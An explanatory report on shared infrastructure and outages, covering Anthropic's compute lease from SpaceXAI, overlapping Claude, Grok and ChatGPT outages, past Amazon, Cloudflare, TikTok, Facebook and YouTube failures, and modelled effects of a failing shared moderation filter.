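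AI developers that are short of chips have little reason to leave any idle. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to spend that sum on computing power and to set up its own data centres. When demand exceeds its long-term supply, the company buys short-term capacity at higher prices. This short-term capacity cost $5.0 billion in one quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

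Spare chips of another make may not help at short notice. Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips need different software, so engineers have to prepare and test a model for each kind in advance.

A new building takes longer still. By Epoch AI's dates, Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips running 131 days after the first roadworks. That was very fast for a site of this size, and the builders were converting an existing building. The site took about 15 months to reach its current capacity.

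### Renting from a rival

Grok's developer, xAI, is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and trades as SpaceXAI. In May 2026 it leased all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, reports that Anthropic later booked capacity in the larger Colossus 2 and that Google also bought capacity from SpaceXAI.

Anthropic planned to use the site for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, and not just for training new models. Its co-founder Tom Brown said the company would soon be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus", Techopedia reports. A fault in Memphis could therefore interrupt Claude within seconds, whereas a fault during training would only delay a future model.

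Musk said on X that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk. It is unclear whether the contract contains such a right, but SpaceX did not need one to end the deal. According to its share prospectus, which Willison quotes, the rent was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice.

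The terms have since changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus in October described two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither side can give notice to end the first agreement before January 2027 or the second before March 2027. Anthropic is therefore safe from a contractual exit until about April 2027, but after notice it would have only 90 days to replace the capacity, less time than the first phase of Colossus 1 took to build. The sites that should eventually replace this capacity are due later than that.

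SpaceX has a strong reason not to use the exit, since Anthropic is already its largest customer and the rent comes to about $37 billion a year at full delivery. Sudden eviction seems much less likely than an ordinary breakdown. Anthropic also has other suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Memphis would not necessarily take all of Claude offline.

More competitors may end up sharing the same data centres. SpaceX expects to sign more contracts of this kind and will keep using its data centres for its own work, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*.

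### The outages of 3 September 2026

The companies' statements and status pages give these times for the Thursday morning, in Pacific time:

| Service | Began | Ended | Length | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | Nearly 3 hours | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:05 | About 3½ hours | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 | 8:17 | 34 minutes | A routing error |

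ChatGPT's problems may have lasted longer than the table shows. OpenAI gave WIRED the times for the routing error, but its status page kept an incident open until 9:55, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the page also recorded a second period of errors. All three services had problems between 7:43 and 8:17, although Claude and ChatGPT failed only for some users. People also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google confirmed none.

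Early suspicion fell on the big cloud and network companies. In ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Cloudflare said its services were operating normally. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime. Some coverage blamed Microsoft's East US region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region on that day in Microsoft's official outage history.

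Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologized to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. The Memphis failure therefore affected at least some of the company's tenants. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but it did not name an outside supplier and declined to comment to WIRED.

The times are suggestive. If two services fail independently n₁ and n₂ times in a period of T hours, and their failures last d₁ and d₂ hours, the expected number of overlaps is about

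n₁n₂(d₁ + d₂)/T

Suppose that in a quarter (2,160 hours) Claude has 40 three-hour incidents and Grok has ten that last three and a half hours each. The formula gives an average of 1.2 overlaps, so most quarters would have at least one by chance. But their incidents would start within seven minutes of each other only about once in six years.

That calculation overstates the evidence for a link. Both services probably fail more often on US weekday mornings, when use climbs and engineers release updates. The times on a status page are also approximate, and anyone looking back at an outage can find some coincidence to measure.

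Claude's recovery is consistent with losing a data centre but doesn't prove it. The fault affected some models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but not all of them. By 8:25, more than an hour and a half before Grok recovered, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Anthropic could have been moving work from Memphis to other data centres, or repairing something unrelated.

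SpaceXAI did not say what broke or which of its data centres was involved. If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs elsewhere, perhaps in Colossus 2, where Anthropic also has capacity. The most likely explanation is that a problem in Memphis contributed to Claude's outage. There is much less reason to think that it caused ChatGPT's outage, which began 73 minutes after Grok's and which OpenAI attributed to its own routing.

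Routing errors can also start inside a company. In another incident, OpenAI released a configuration update with routing changes that didn't work with an internal service. OpenAI later explained that the service could no longer fetch users' data, so logins and conversations failed.

### When the backup fails too

A platform that buys Claude as a backup for Grok doesn't have two independent suppliers if both models run in Memphis. Buying Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud spared customers most of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, and it might help here too. That depends on where those companies run Claude, which the platform would have to ask them.

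Failures can also spread between services that share no equipment. Suppose three assistants each receive 100 million requests an hour and can handle 120 million. If two fail and 20% of their requests go to the third, it receives 140 million and becomes overloaded. Some people on X suggested this happened to ChatGPT on 3 September. The order of events fits, but OpenAI's brief explanation neither supports the theory nor rules it out.

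Coincidental outages on the same day are also becoming more common. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Across four major AI apps, the total rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026). If every app's rate rose by the same factor of 8.5, two unconnected apps would pass that threshold on the same day about 72 times as often (8.5²).

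Overlapping outages can affect customers in much the same way whether or not they share a cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that separate failures in the same few hours can defeat a plan to switch between a handful of AI providers.

### Amazon's missing address

On the night of 19 October 2025, a large part of the internet lost contact with Amazon's DynamoDB database, although the database was still working. DynamoDB runs in Amazon's group of data centres in northern Virginia, and many of Amazon's other services depend on it. Programs get its numerical address from the domain name system (DNS).

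Amazon's post-mortem describes how automated software deleted that address. One program regularly writes a plan listing the addresses to use. Several copies of a second program apply the plans, so updates continue if one copy fails. That night one copy was running very late and installed an old plan over a newer one. Another copy was clearing out old plans at the time, and it deleted the one that had just become active. This left the database's name without an address, and the automation could not repair the record by itself.

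Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than half a day. The system that starts new rented servers uses DynamoDB to track physical machines. When the database came back, that system had so many records to renew that it fell further behind, and engineers had to limit its incoming work and restart some of its parts. New servers did not start normally again until the following afternoon.

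Snapchat, Reddit, the encrypted messenger Signal and the AI search service Perplexity all had problems. Signal's encryption couldn't prevent this, because messages can't arrive if the servers that relay them are unreachable. Someone who switched from Snapchat to Signal that morning could have found both broken, although the apps have different owners and very different software.

The extra copies of the second program were there to protect the system against a crash, but they also meant that two copies could interfere with each other. Amazon switched off the automation worldwide while it fixed the flaw, because other regions used the same software.

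### Cloudflare's oversized file

Four weeks later, on 18 November 2025, a file for a machine-learning model at Cloudflare stopped traffic to X and ChatGPT. Cloudflare uses the model to estimate whether each request to a customer's website comes from a person or a bot. The file, called a "feature file", lists the characteristics of a request that the model should consider. Cloudflare regenerates it every few minutes to keep the model up to date with new attacks, and sends it to machines throughout its network.

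According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, the failure went through these steps:

1. Engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that builds the feature file began to return duplicate rows.
2. The file doubled in size and went out to the whole network.
3. The software that reads it had a fixed limit of 200 features. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file.
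4. Because the same software relays customers' traffic, visitors got error pages.

At first, only some parts of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, and engineers suspected an attack. After about three hours, they stopped sending out new files and restored an old one, and most traffic began to flow normally.

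Shopify, Dropbox, Coinbase and the credit-rating company Moody's also had trouble, according to OPB's *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025). ITPro's *A massive Cloudflare outage has taken down X and OpenAI* reports that Downdetector, a site people use to check for outages, was affected too. Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, wrote that the company had "failed our customers and the broader Internet", according to MediaPost.

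The bad file caused an obvious outage for some customers, but others were on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, which marked the request as almost certainly automated. Sites that blocked bots could then turn away real people without any obvious sign of a fault, while there was no visible effect on sites that ignored the score.

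X and OpenAI both depended on a classifier that neither had built and that had no part in ranking posts or writing answers. The model had not become less accurate, and neither company had changed anything. Separate data centres would not have helped, because requests could not get past Cloudflare to reach them.

Amazon and Cloudflare both used automation to spread a change quickly across many machines. Fast updates help against bots because they give attackers less time, but engineers also have less time to catch a bad file. A company can reduce this risk by sending each file to a few machines first and keeping the last working version. Cloudflare already rolled out many of its software releases more gradually than this file.

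### A week of separate failures in November 2026

The outages of mid-November 2026 were probably not a common-cause failure, although they looked like one. Within a few days, Microsoft's email service failed, many people could not use JPMorgan Chase's banking services, and the US aviation authority grounded flights nationwide. Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports in the United States in a week, the most in a year, according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026). But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

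The organizations gave different explanations. Microsoft cited an old bug, more traffic and reduced server capacity, while Chase blamed an internal software fault. The aviation authority said a flood of network traffic had destabilized old equipment. Walker found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking, and the engineer Liz Fong-Jones said the incidents had very little in common.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. Models can now find security flaws very quickly, so organizations are hurrying to patch their software, and a hurried patch can cause an outage. If thousands of companies rush to patch in the same month, more of their failures will fall in that month even if they use different suppliers. Those failures would be much less closely timed than failures caused by a crash in a shared data centre.

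### Sites and suppliers without names

Customers often can't find out which of their suppliers depend on the same site. In July 2026, OpenAI reported errors in 18 parts of its service and said it was working on a fix with a "downstream infrastructure provider". When BTW Media covered the incident, OpenAI had not named the provider or said where the fault was, so a customer with a second AI supplier had no way to tell whether that supplier used the same provider.

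Financial filings reveal some of these ties, but larger ties are not necessarily disclosed in more detail. The lease in Memphis is unusually well documented because SpaceX described it in its prospectus. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's arrangements with Google and Amazon are among its largest, but they appear in those suppliers' accounts only as part of much bigger totals.

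A platform with a complete list of contracts would still lack the information it needs most. It could see that Anthropic rents a building, but not which Claude models run there on a given day or how much of the work Anthropic could move if the building failed. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that when several providers fail together without a clear cause, businesses can't judge how likely it is to happen again. The providers have some good reasons for secrecy, since a public map of critical sites would help attackers and competitors. They could tell large customers in confidence, but a platform would still have to compare the answers from all its suppliers to find a site they share.

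## What past failures did to what people saw

Companies usually report how long an outage lasted, but seldom how it changed the posts and videos people saw. Some figures from before and after a failure or an abrupt change exist for TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. When a data centre lost power in January 2026, new posts almost disappeared from TikTok in the United States, and users noticed within hours. A fault in Facebook's ranking lasted about five months after engineers first saw its effects, and the public learned of it only from a leaked report.

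### TikTok's power failure

On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced that a joint venture had taken over its US business. Oracle, the cloud company that hosts the American app, has a 15% stake, as do the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX, according to Reuters' *Oracle Blames TikTok Content Issues on Data Center Outage* (2026). Oracle's executive chairman, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump.

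Three days later, at about 4 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 25 January, the app began to fail. A winter storm had cut the power at one of Oracle's data centres. This caused network and storage faults that affected tens of thousands of servers, according to the TikTok statement quoted in PetaPixel's *After a Disastrous First Week, TikTok US Says its Service is Restored* (2026). The faults outlasted the power cut, and TikTok did not declare the app back to normal until 1 February. The outage also affected other apps the company runs.

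Users described several problems, and TikTok explained only some of them:

| What users saw | TikTok's explanation |
|---|---|
| Videos did not upload, or stayed "under review" | The outage had slowed uploads |
| New videos had no views or likes, and earnings were missing | A display error, with the real data safe |
| Feeds filled with generic videos or repeated the same few | None given directly |
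| The app blocked private messages containing the word "Epstein" | No rule against the word; cause under investigation |

The generic videos are the clearest sign that the failure changed what people saw. TikTok normally tailors each feed closely to the viewer, but from that Sunday users reported many videos unrelated to their interests, according to Engadget's *A TikTok US power outage caused a 'cascading systems failure'* (2026). A likely explanation is that the software could no longer fetch people's viewing histories and fell back on videos that are popular with everyone. The repeats may have come from a stored list that the system could not refresh.

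Some users also complained that their feeds had far less political content than before. A fallback to generic videos would have had that effect on anyone who usually watched a lot of politics, even if nobody at TikTok had changed the rules.

### Why users suspected censorship

The outage came after one or more federal immigration agents shot dead a nurse, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis on Saturday 24 January. The comedian Megan Stalter tried several times that night to upload a video to TikTok calling for the abolition of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), then deleted her account. On Instagram, people reposted the same video more than 12,000 times, Andrew reports in *TikTok users complain anti-ICE videos won't upload. The company blames tech issues*.

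The power failure doesn't explain every complaint. Stalter seems to have started trying a few hours before the outage began. Jen Hamilton, a nurse with more than 4.5 million followers, could not upload a video about immigration agents on 22 January, three days before the storm cut the power. But some uploads fail on any day. If a million people each post a video and one upload in a thousand fails, a thousand people will be affected, and after a shocking news event many of their videos will be about it.

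Some of TikTok's messages made technical faults look like deliberate decisions. A video that stayed "under review" could be waiting for a moderator or stuck because of a broken server. People who could not send the word "Epstein" got a warning that their message might violate TikTok's guidelines. Jeffrey Epstein was a convicted sex offender whose past connection with Trump had troubled the administration for months.

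By the time NPR's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) appeared on 27 January, tests had shown that some users could send the word "Epstein" and others could not. A fault could cause this pattern if some servers had a damaged list of forbidden terms, because only the messages that passed through those servers would be blocked. A new rule that TikTok was introducing gradually could also cause it. The power cut alone is a poor explanation for a warning about one name.

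California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review and said his office had independently confirmed cases of suppressed content. Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* describes one test, in which the office tried to send a message containing "Epstein" and got the warning. This confirms that the app blocked the word, but it doesn't show why.

The problem with view counts went well beyond political posts. Posts by the NFL and by people writing about HIV or being ill also showed zero views, according to Reason (2026). *Censorship questions for TikTok* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that creators could see zero views even on videos that people had watched.

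### Posts on every topic fell together

Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven colleagues tested the accusations in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They tracked public videos with certain keywords from 1 to 29 January. Some keywords concerned the shootings in Minneapolis ("ice", "alex pretti" and "renee good", a woman an ICE agent had killed). Others were political but less closely tied to Minneapolis ("trump" and "epstein"), and some were not political ("recipe" and "oscar"). The analysis covered more than 100,000 videos, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

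The number of new TikTok posts on every topic dropped to almost zero on 25 January. If TikTok had been suppressing politics, political posts should have fallen, but posts on other topics, such as recipes, should not have. Posts about ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. There was no comparable drop on 22 January, when the ownership changed. Total video views also fell sharply after the outage and then began to recover, for both political and non-political topics.

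The view totals are weaker evidence than the post counts. TikTok said its counters were showing false zeros, so some of the apparent fall in views may have been a counting error. Even so, the data fit an outage much better than a ban on political topics.

The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller change. Suppose 1,000 posts a day mention ICE and 600 of them criticize it. If TikTok hid one in twenty of the critical posts, the total would fall only to 970, a drop too small to distinguish from the ordinary effect of the news. TikTok could also have suppressed one side's posts while the other side's increased, leaving the total about the same. The researchers could not examine private messages, so their study does not cover the blocked word in those messages. They also had no data from users' feeds, so they could not directly test whether TikTok was recommending less politics.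 Their choice of keywords also limits the result.

The researchers also warn against accusing platforms based on a few anecdotes. If people will accuse a company of favouring the government whether or not it does, the company has less to lose by doing so. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend".

### What users did next

In the five days after TikTok changed owners, Americans deleted the app nearly 150% more often than usual. According to EMARKETER's *TikTok uninstalls surge 150% after app's US takeover*, many of them cited the app's privacy policy, including a passage about data on immigration status that was already in the 2024 version. The outage, the new owners and the policy all came within a few days, so it's impossible to tell from the deletions how much the outage contributed.

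Most people stayed on TikTok. EMARKETER's *TikTok user activity bounces back following errors and uninstalls* cites estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb that TikTok had 92 million daily US users before the change, about 88 million at the low point and over 90 million soon afterwards. Digital Watch's *User activity stabilises as TikTok recovers from transition disruption* gives the low point as 86 to 88 million.

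Two small rivals briefly gained users. UpScrolled peaked at 138,500 daily users and Skylight Social at 81,200, but both soon lost much of that audience. Even if everyone on the two apps at their peaks had just left TikTok, they would make up only about 5% of the four million people it lost. The figures don't show whether the rest went to a large rival such as Instagram, or what news they read there. They also count people who opened TikTok and found a broken feed as users, so probably far more than four million people lost their usual source of news or entertainment for a day.

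Some people who stayed changed how they spoke. Hamilton began to discuss immigration raids in code, posing as a "fashion influencer" in front of a photo of a boy whom agents had taken away. Creators who believe a platform is censoring them may censor themselves, and they can keep doing so after engineers have repaired the servers.

### Later failures at TikTok

Oracle had another failure on 3 March. A network fault at its data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, began at about 8:24 a.m. Eastern time and lasted almost 20 hours. Mendes reports in *US TikTok service disrupted by second Oracle outage in a month* that TikTok users had delays when posting. Because Oracle listed the fault on its status page and TikTok acknowledged it the same day, people had less reason to look for a hidden motive.

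Websites that track outages can miss this kind of partial failure. Outage.Report's *Is TikTok down?* has no entry for 3 March. For January, it shows just under ten hours of disruption, based on 338 user reports, although TikTok took a week to restore the app fully. People are more likely to report an app that won't open than one that opens but is slower than usual to publish a video.

Different trackers can also disagree. On 26 August, Downdetector reported that users were having problems with TikTok, while StatusGator listed the app as working. A week earlier, StatusGator had recorded a failure of search and page loading that lasted an hour and 43 minutes. In late June and early July, it had recorded posts becoming unavailable after users shared them. TikTok never publicly acknowledged these incidents, according to StatusGator records described in International Business Times' *TikTok Down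 Now?* (2026). A creator who suspected censorship when a post vanished in June would have had no official explanation to weigh against that suspicion.

On 24 November, nearly 26,000 people reported trouble with TikTok to Downdetector, starting just after 2 p.m. Eastern time (Silverman, 2026, *Is TikTok Down?*). This time the rumours were about a cyberattack, but IBTimes UK found no evidence of one (2026, *TikTok Down in US and UK*). The trouble turned out to be a "technical issue" that was over by the evening (Richardson and Weaver, 2026, *TikTok 'technical issue' resolved after users report issues with platform*). In both January and November, people with little information seem to have blamed whatever already worried them. The outages of mid-November had made hacking an obvious suspect, just as the new owners had made censorship one in January. The reports show that such rumours spread,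 but not how many people believed them.

### Facebook's ranking fault

Facebook leaves up some posts it considers harmful but shows them lower in the feed. These include posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers have repeatedly caught spreading false claims. In October 2021, Facebook's engineers noticed that some of these posts were getting more views instead of fewer.

The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) is based on an internal Facebook report of a "massive ranking failure". At times, accounts with a record of misinformation got up to 30% more views. Facebook also failed to demote posts its systems had identified as probable nudity or violence, and posts from Russian state media, which it had promised to stop recommending after Russia invaded Ukraine. The company could not find the cause at first. The surge in views faded after a few weeks,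 then returned several times until the company fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

Meta confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. Spokesman Joe Osborne told The Verge that the company had found inconsistencies on five occasions, with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". According to AFP's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), Osborne said the report vastly overstated the problem and that it affected very few views. Most posts are not eligible for demotion, and Facebook's fact-checking labels, removals and other kinds of demotion still worked.

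The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The internal report said the fault had exposed as much as half of all views in the feed to possible risks. That probably means the faulty software handled up to half of the views, not that half of the posts people saw were harmful. If, for example, the posts that Facebook wants to demote normally get 1% of views, a 30% rise in views of those posts would increase their share to about 1.3%. Meta could fairly call this small, but on a service with a billion views a day, it would mean 3 million extra views of such posts a day. Osborne gave neither news outlet a number of views, so outsiders can't check which description fits better.

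A 30% rise also suggests that demotion was only partly failing. If demotion normally halves a post's views, switching it off completely would double them, so a 30% rise would mean it failed about 30% of the time. Engineers who tested a few posts could easily have found every one correctly demoted, which may help explain why the search took so long.

According to the internal documents, the fault had been in the software since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Users were unlikely to discover it because they never see a feed's correct order to compare with the one on their screen. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in a system of this size and asked "How would we even know?" about such accidents.

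### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of Covid-19. Until then, its software had flagged videos that might break the rules, and people usually decided whether to remove them. With fewer reviewers, YouTube could either act only on the videos they had time to check or let the software remove more by itself. It chose the second option, and the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* reports that the company called this "over-enforcement".

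This decision was deliberate, but its effect was much like that of a filter that fails closed. YouTube published figures, so the harm is easier to estimate than at Facebook. The table combines numbers from Tubefilter (2020), TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*, with the rates and the first-quarter reinstatements calculated from them.

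| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

Appeals doubled and so did their success rate, so reinstatements roughly quadrupled. The share of removals that led to an appeal barely changed, so a platform that watched only that share would have missed the drop in accuracy that the success rate clearly showed.

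Reinstatements undercount mistakes, because many people never appeal. People had less reason to appeal that spring, since YouTube did not issue strikes (penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel) for videos it removed without human review. If one wrongful removal in five led to an appeal, about 800,000 of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes. But most of the extra removals may have been correct, and people stuck at home may have uploaded more videos that broke the rules.

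The increase was steepest where YouTube had decided to tolerate more mistakes. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Classifiers can confuse videos that document violence, such as news footage from a war, with propaganda, so these videos were probably at particular risk of being removed by mistake.

Viewers had almost no way to notice the removals. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. So for nearly 5 million videos, the uploader was the only member of the public who could have known about the removal. YouTube announced in September 2020 that it was bringing back more human reviewers, about six months after sending them home.

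### Telling a fault from a policy

Researchers had two strong clues that an outage caused the fall in TikTok posts. The fall began at the same time as a known power failure, and it affected posts about recipes as much as posts about politics. Outsiders would have had neither clue about Facebook's fault, which began without any visible event and mainly benefited accounts that spread misinformation. The fault also came and went, and to anyone outside the company it would have looked like a decision to relax the rules.

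YouTube's removals could have misled people in the opposite direction. A creator who lost a harmless video might have blamed a malfunction, although the software was working as YouTube intended. Creators had to trust the company's public explanation to tell the difference.

Outsiders can reach the wrong answer even with a large amount of data. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour in April 2026. They compared the reach, measured as views per 1,000 followers, of accounts on opposite sides of immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine.

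Treating tens of thousands of hourly readings as separate pieces of evidence made one side appear to reach fewer people than the other. The p-value, the chance of seeing a gap this large if there were no real difference, was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The gap disappeared when each account was reduced to a single value.

The huge number of readings had created false confidence. A video's views at 3 p.m. are nearly the same as its views at 2 p.m., so the second reading adds little information. The formula for the worth of a panel of similar models applies here too. The typical video had 99 readings. If their correlation was 0.9, they were worth

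99 / (1 + 98 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1

independent readings. The accounts on the side that seemed suppressed also had more followers, and in the comparison on Israel and Palestine they posted mostly in Arabic. Both differences could affect views per follower without any suppression.

Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that TikTok was not moderately or heavily suppressing either side on Trump or on Israel and Palestine. They had too few videos about immigration enforcement to judge that issue. Using the same method, they found that viewers reacted more often to anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos, so the method could detect a clear difference. But the 67 accounts were hand-picked, and the study began two months after TikTok's recovery, so the study can't establish what happened in January.

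Individual creators have much less evidence. In a US survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, people who concluded that a platform was secretly limiting their reach most often relied on a drop in likes, views or similar figures (44%). TikTok's false zeros would have looked like such a drop. A real drop can also happen because the audience has lost interest. Only the platform's own logs could separate how widely it offered a video from how people responded.

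TikTok has said that its algorithm did not change under the new owners. Guinaudeau told NPR that outsiders could detect a change as drastic as removing all political content, but that subtle changes are nearly impossible to find without more data. For now, Guinaudeau said, the company "can say just about anything related to algorithm changes", and researchers cannot verify it.

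## What a failure across several platforms would do

Nobody has measured what happens when an AI component shared by several rival platforms fails, and the most similar events provide little evidence. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all went down for several hours on 4 October 2021, but they have one owner and the fault was in its own network. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages in September 2026, but their providers have identified no common cause, as CircleID notes. Any estimate therefore has to combine evidence about single companies with assumed figures, and different assumptions could change the result considerably.

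Suppose that a group of platforms that together receive 100 million new posts a day use the same filter. That is a lot for one vendor, about 27 times what Bluesky's users write. But Perspective API handled five times as many requests a day at its peak, although not all of them came from platforms checking new posts. Suppose also that 2% of the posts are harmful and that the filter normally catches 60% of those.

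### Six hours without a shared filter

If the filter's servers crash for six hours, people will write 25 million posts in that time, 500,000 of them harmful. The effect depends on what each platform's software does when it gets no answer (the table ignores the filter's ordinary false alarms):

| | Filter working | Platforms fail open | Platforms fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts that readers can see | 200,000 | 500,000 | None until the filter returns |
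| Harmless posts held back | None | None | 24.5 million |

Failing open lets through 300,000 extra harmful posts and raises the harmful share of visible posts from about 0.8% to 2%. Many readers might not notice, though regular targets of abuse probably would. Failing closed holds up all 25 million posts, and everyone who tries to post finds out within minutes.

Small platforms with no filter of their own are the most exposed. Lists of known illegal images would still work if the platform stores them on its own machines. An old classifier that catches 40% of harmful posts would cut the number of extra harmful posts getting through from 300,000 to 100,000. Human reviewers could not replace the failed filter. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each post gets through 720 in six hours, so checking every post would take nearly 35,000 reviewers.

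The disruption would also continue after the repair. If the filter can check 150 million posts a day while 100 million new ones arrive, it needs another 12 hours to clear the 25 million that are waiting. By then a warning about a flooded road would be useless. Platforms that failed open would face the same backlog if they went back to find the harmful posts, and people would already have read and copied many of them.

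### A silent fault that lasts two weeks

Now suppose an update leaves the filter running but makes it wrongly remove one more post in every hundred. Over two weeks, that comes to about 14 million posts. If the mistakes were spread evenly across users, they would be a nuisance, because someone who posts twice a day would lose about one more post every seven weeks.

Wrongful removals probably would not be spread evenly, since filters make more mistakes on some dialects and subjects than on others. If filters wrongly removed 1% of all posts, and all of those were in a language that accounts for 2% of posts, half of the posts in that language would disappear. For a language or topic with 5% of posts, a fifth would disappear.

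An author whose post is wrongly removed may try another service. If that service uses the same filter with the same cut-off, it will make the same mistake. The same people therefore lose their posts on every service that shares the filter and its settings, and their readers have no way to know what is missing. A service with a different cut-off or another company's model might keep the post, but that is far from certain.

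Appeals won't help much if the same model decides them. Running it again can correct a random error, but not one that occurs because the model no longer processes a language correctly. Suppose users appeal 3% of the removals, about the rate at YouTube in 2020, and the model repeats its decision 95% of the time. Only 21,000 of the 420,000 appeals would succeed. The 95% is a guess, because there seem to be no published measurements of how often a model reverses its own removals.

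Such appeals could also hide the fault. At YouTube, a jump in successful appeals showed that the software had become less accurate. In this case only one appeal in twenty would succeed, and a platform could take that as evidence that its filter was working well. Human reviewers would reveal the problem quickly, but at three minutes per appeal, the platforms would need about 190 reviewers who read the language, and they may not have that many.

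A fault this large would probably not stay hidden for two weeks, though. The filter normally removes 1.2 million harmful posts a day, and the fault would add a million more, so anyone watching the total would see it nearly double. A fault a tenth as large is more worrying in this respect, because it would raise removals by only 8%, which could be mistaken for a wave of spam. It would still delete one post in twenty in the affected language.

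### Weeks with too little computing

A war or a long power failure could disable a large share of AI computing for weeks. A smaller disruption occurred in March 2026, when Iranian drones "directly struck" two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payment services failed. Further strikes followed, with the last reported in early April, according to Tom's Hardware. At the end of April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected the recovery to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026).

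Many customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. The business news site EnterpriseAM reports that several companies, including Careem and Talabat, were soon running again as services moved to other Amazon data centres in Europe, the United States and Asia. The app of one bank, ADCB, was still down, and EnterpriseAM had to restore some of its own data by hand from local copies. Moving services works if the other data centres have room, which is less certain for AI models that need thousands of scarce chips.

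Platforms that can't move everything have to decide what to switch off. Meta's method is the best documented. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes switches that engineers have used at Facebook, Instagram and Messenger to turn off features people can do without for a while. One switch shows comments in order of time instead of having a model rank them. The switches are grouped into three levels, which aim to cut a product's demand for computing by 5%, 10% and 20%. Cuts of this size suit Meta's usual emergencies, because each group of data centres that could fail together holds only about 5% to 12% of the company's capacity.

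In a test of one product at the deepest level, people spent 11% less time in the app, and comments, reactions and similar activity fell by 5%. These losses are modest compared with an outage. But the tests were short, and engineers needed the switches for less than an hour and a half during the October 2022 surge, the real emergency that Meza and colleagues describe in most detail. People might tolerate a poorer feed for an evening but leave if it lasted two weeks.

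The switches can also make up for only a limited loss of computing. A platform that normally uses 90% of its capacity and cuts demand by a fifth needs 72% of that capacity, so it can lose up to 28%. If it lost 40%, it would have to turn away one request in six. Meta's targets mostly concern ordinary processors, so switching off a feature that relies heavily on AI chips might reduce demand for those chips by more.

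A platform that applied the same principle to its AI functions would probably make cuts in roughly this order:

| Function | Fallback | What people would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Wait | Almost nothing at first |
| Image generation, assistants and summaries | Daily limits or a smaller model | Refusals and poorer answers |
| Translation | An older model, or the original text | Fewer readable posts from abroad |
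| Ranking feeds and comments | A smaller ranker, then newest first | Less relevant posts, more repetition |
| Checking new posts | Small classifiers and stored lists | More spam, or delays in posting |

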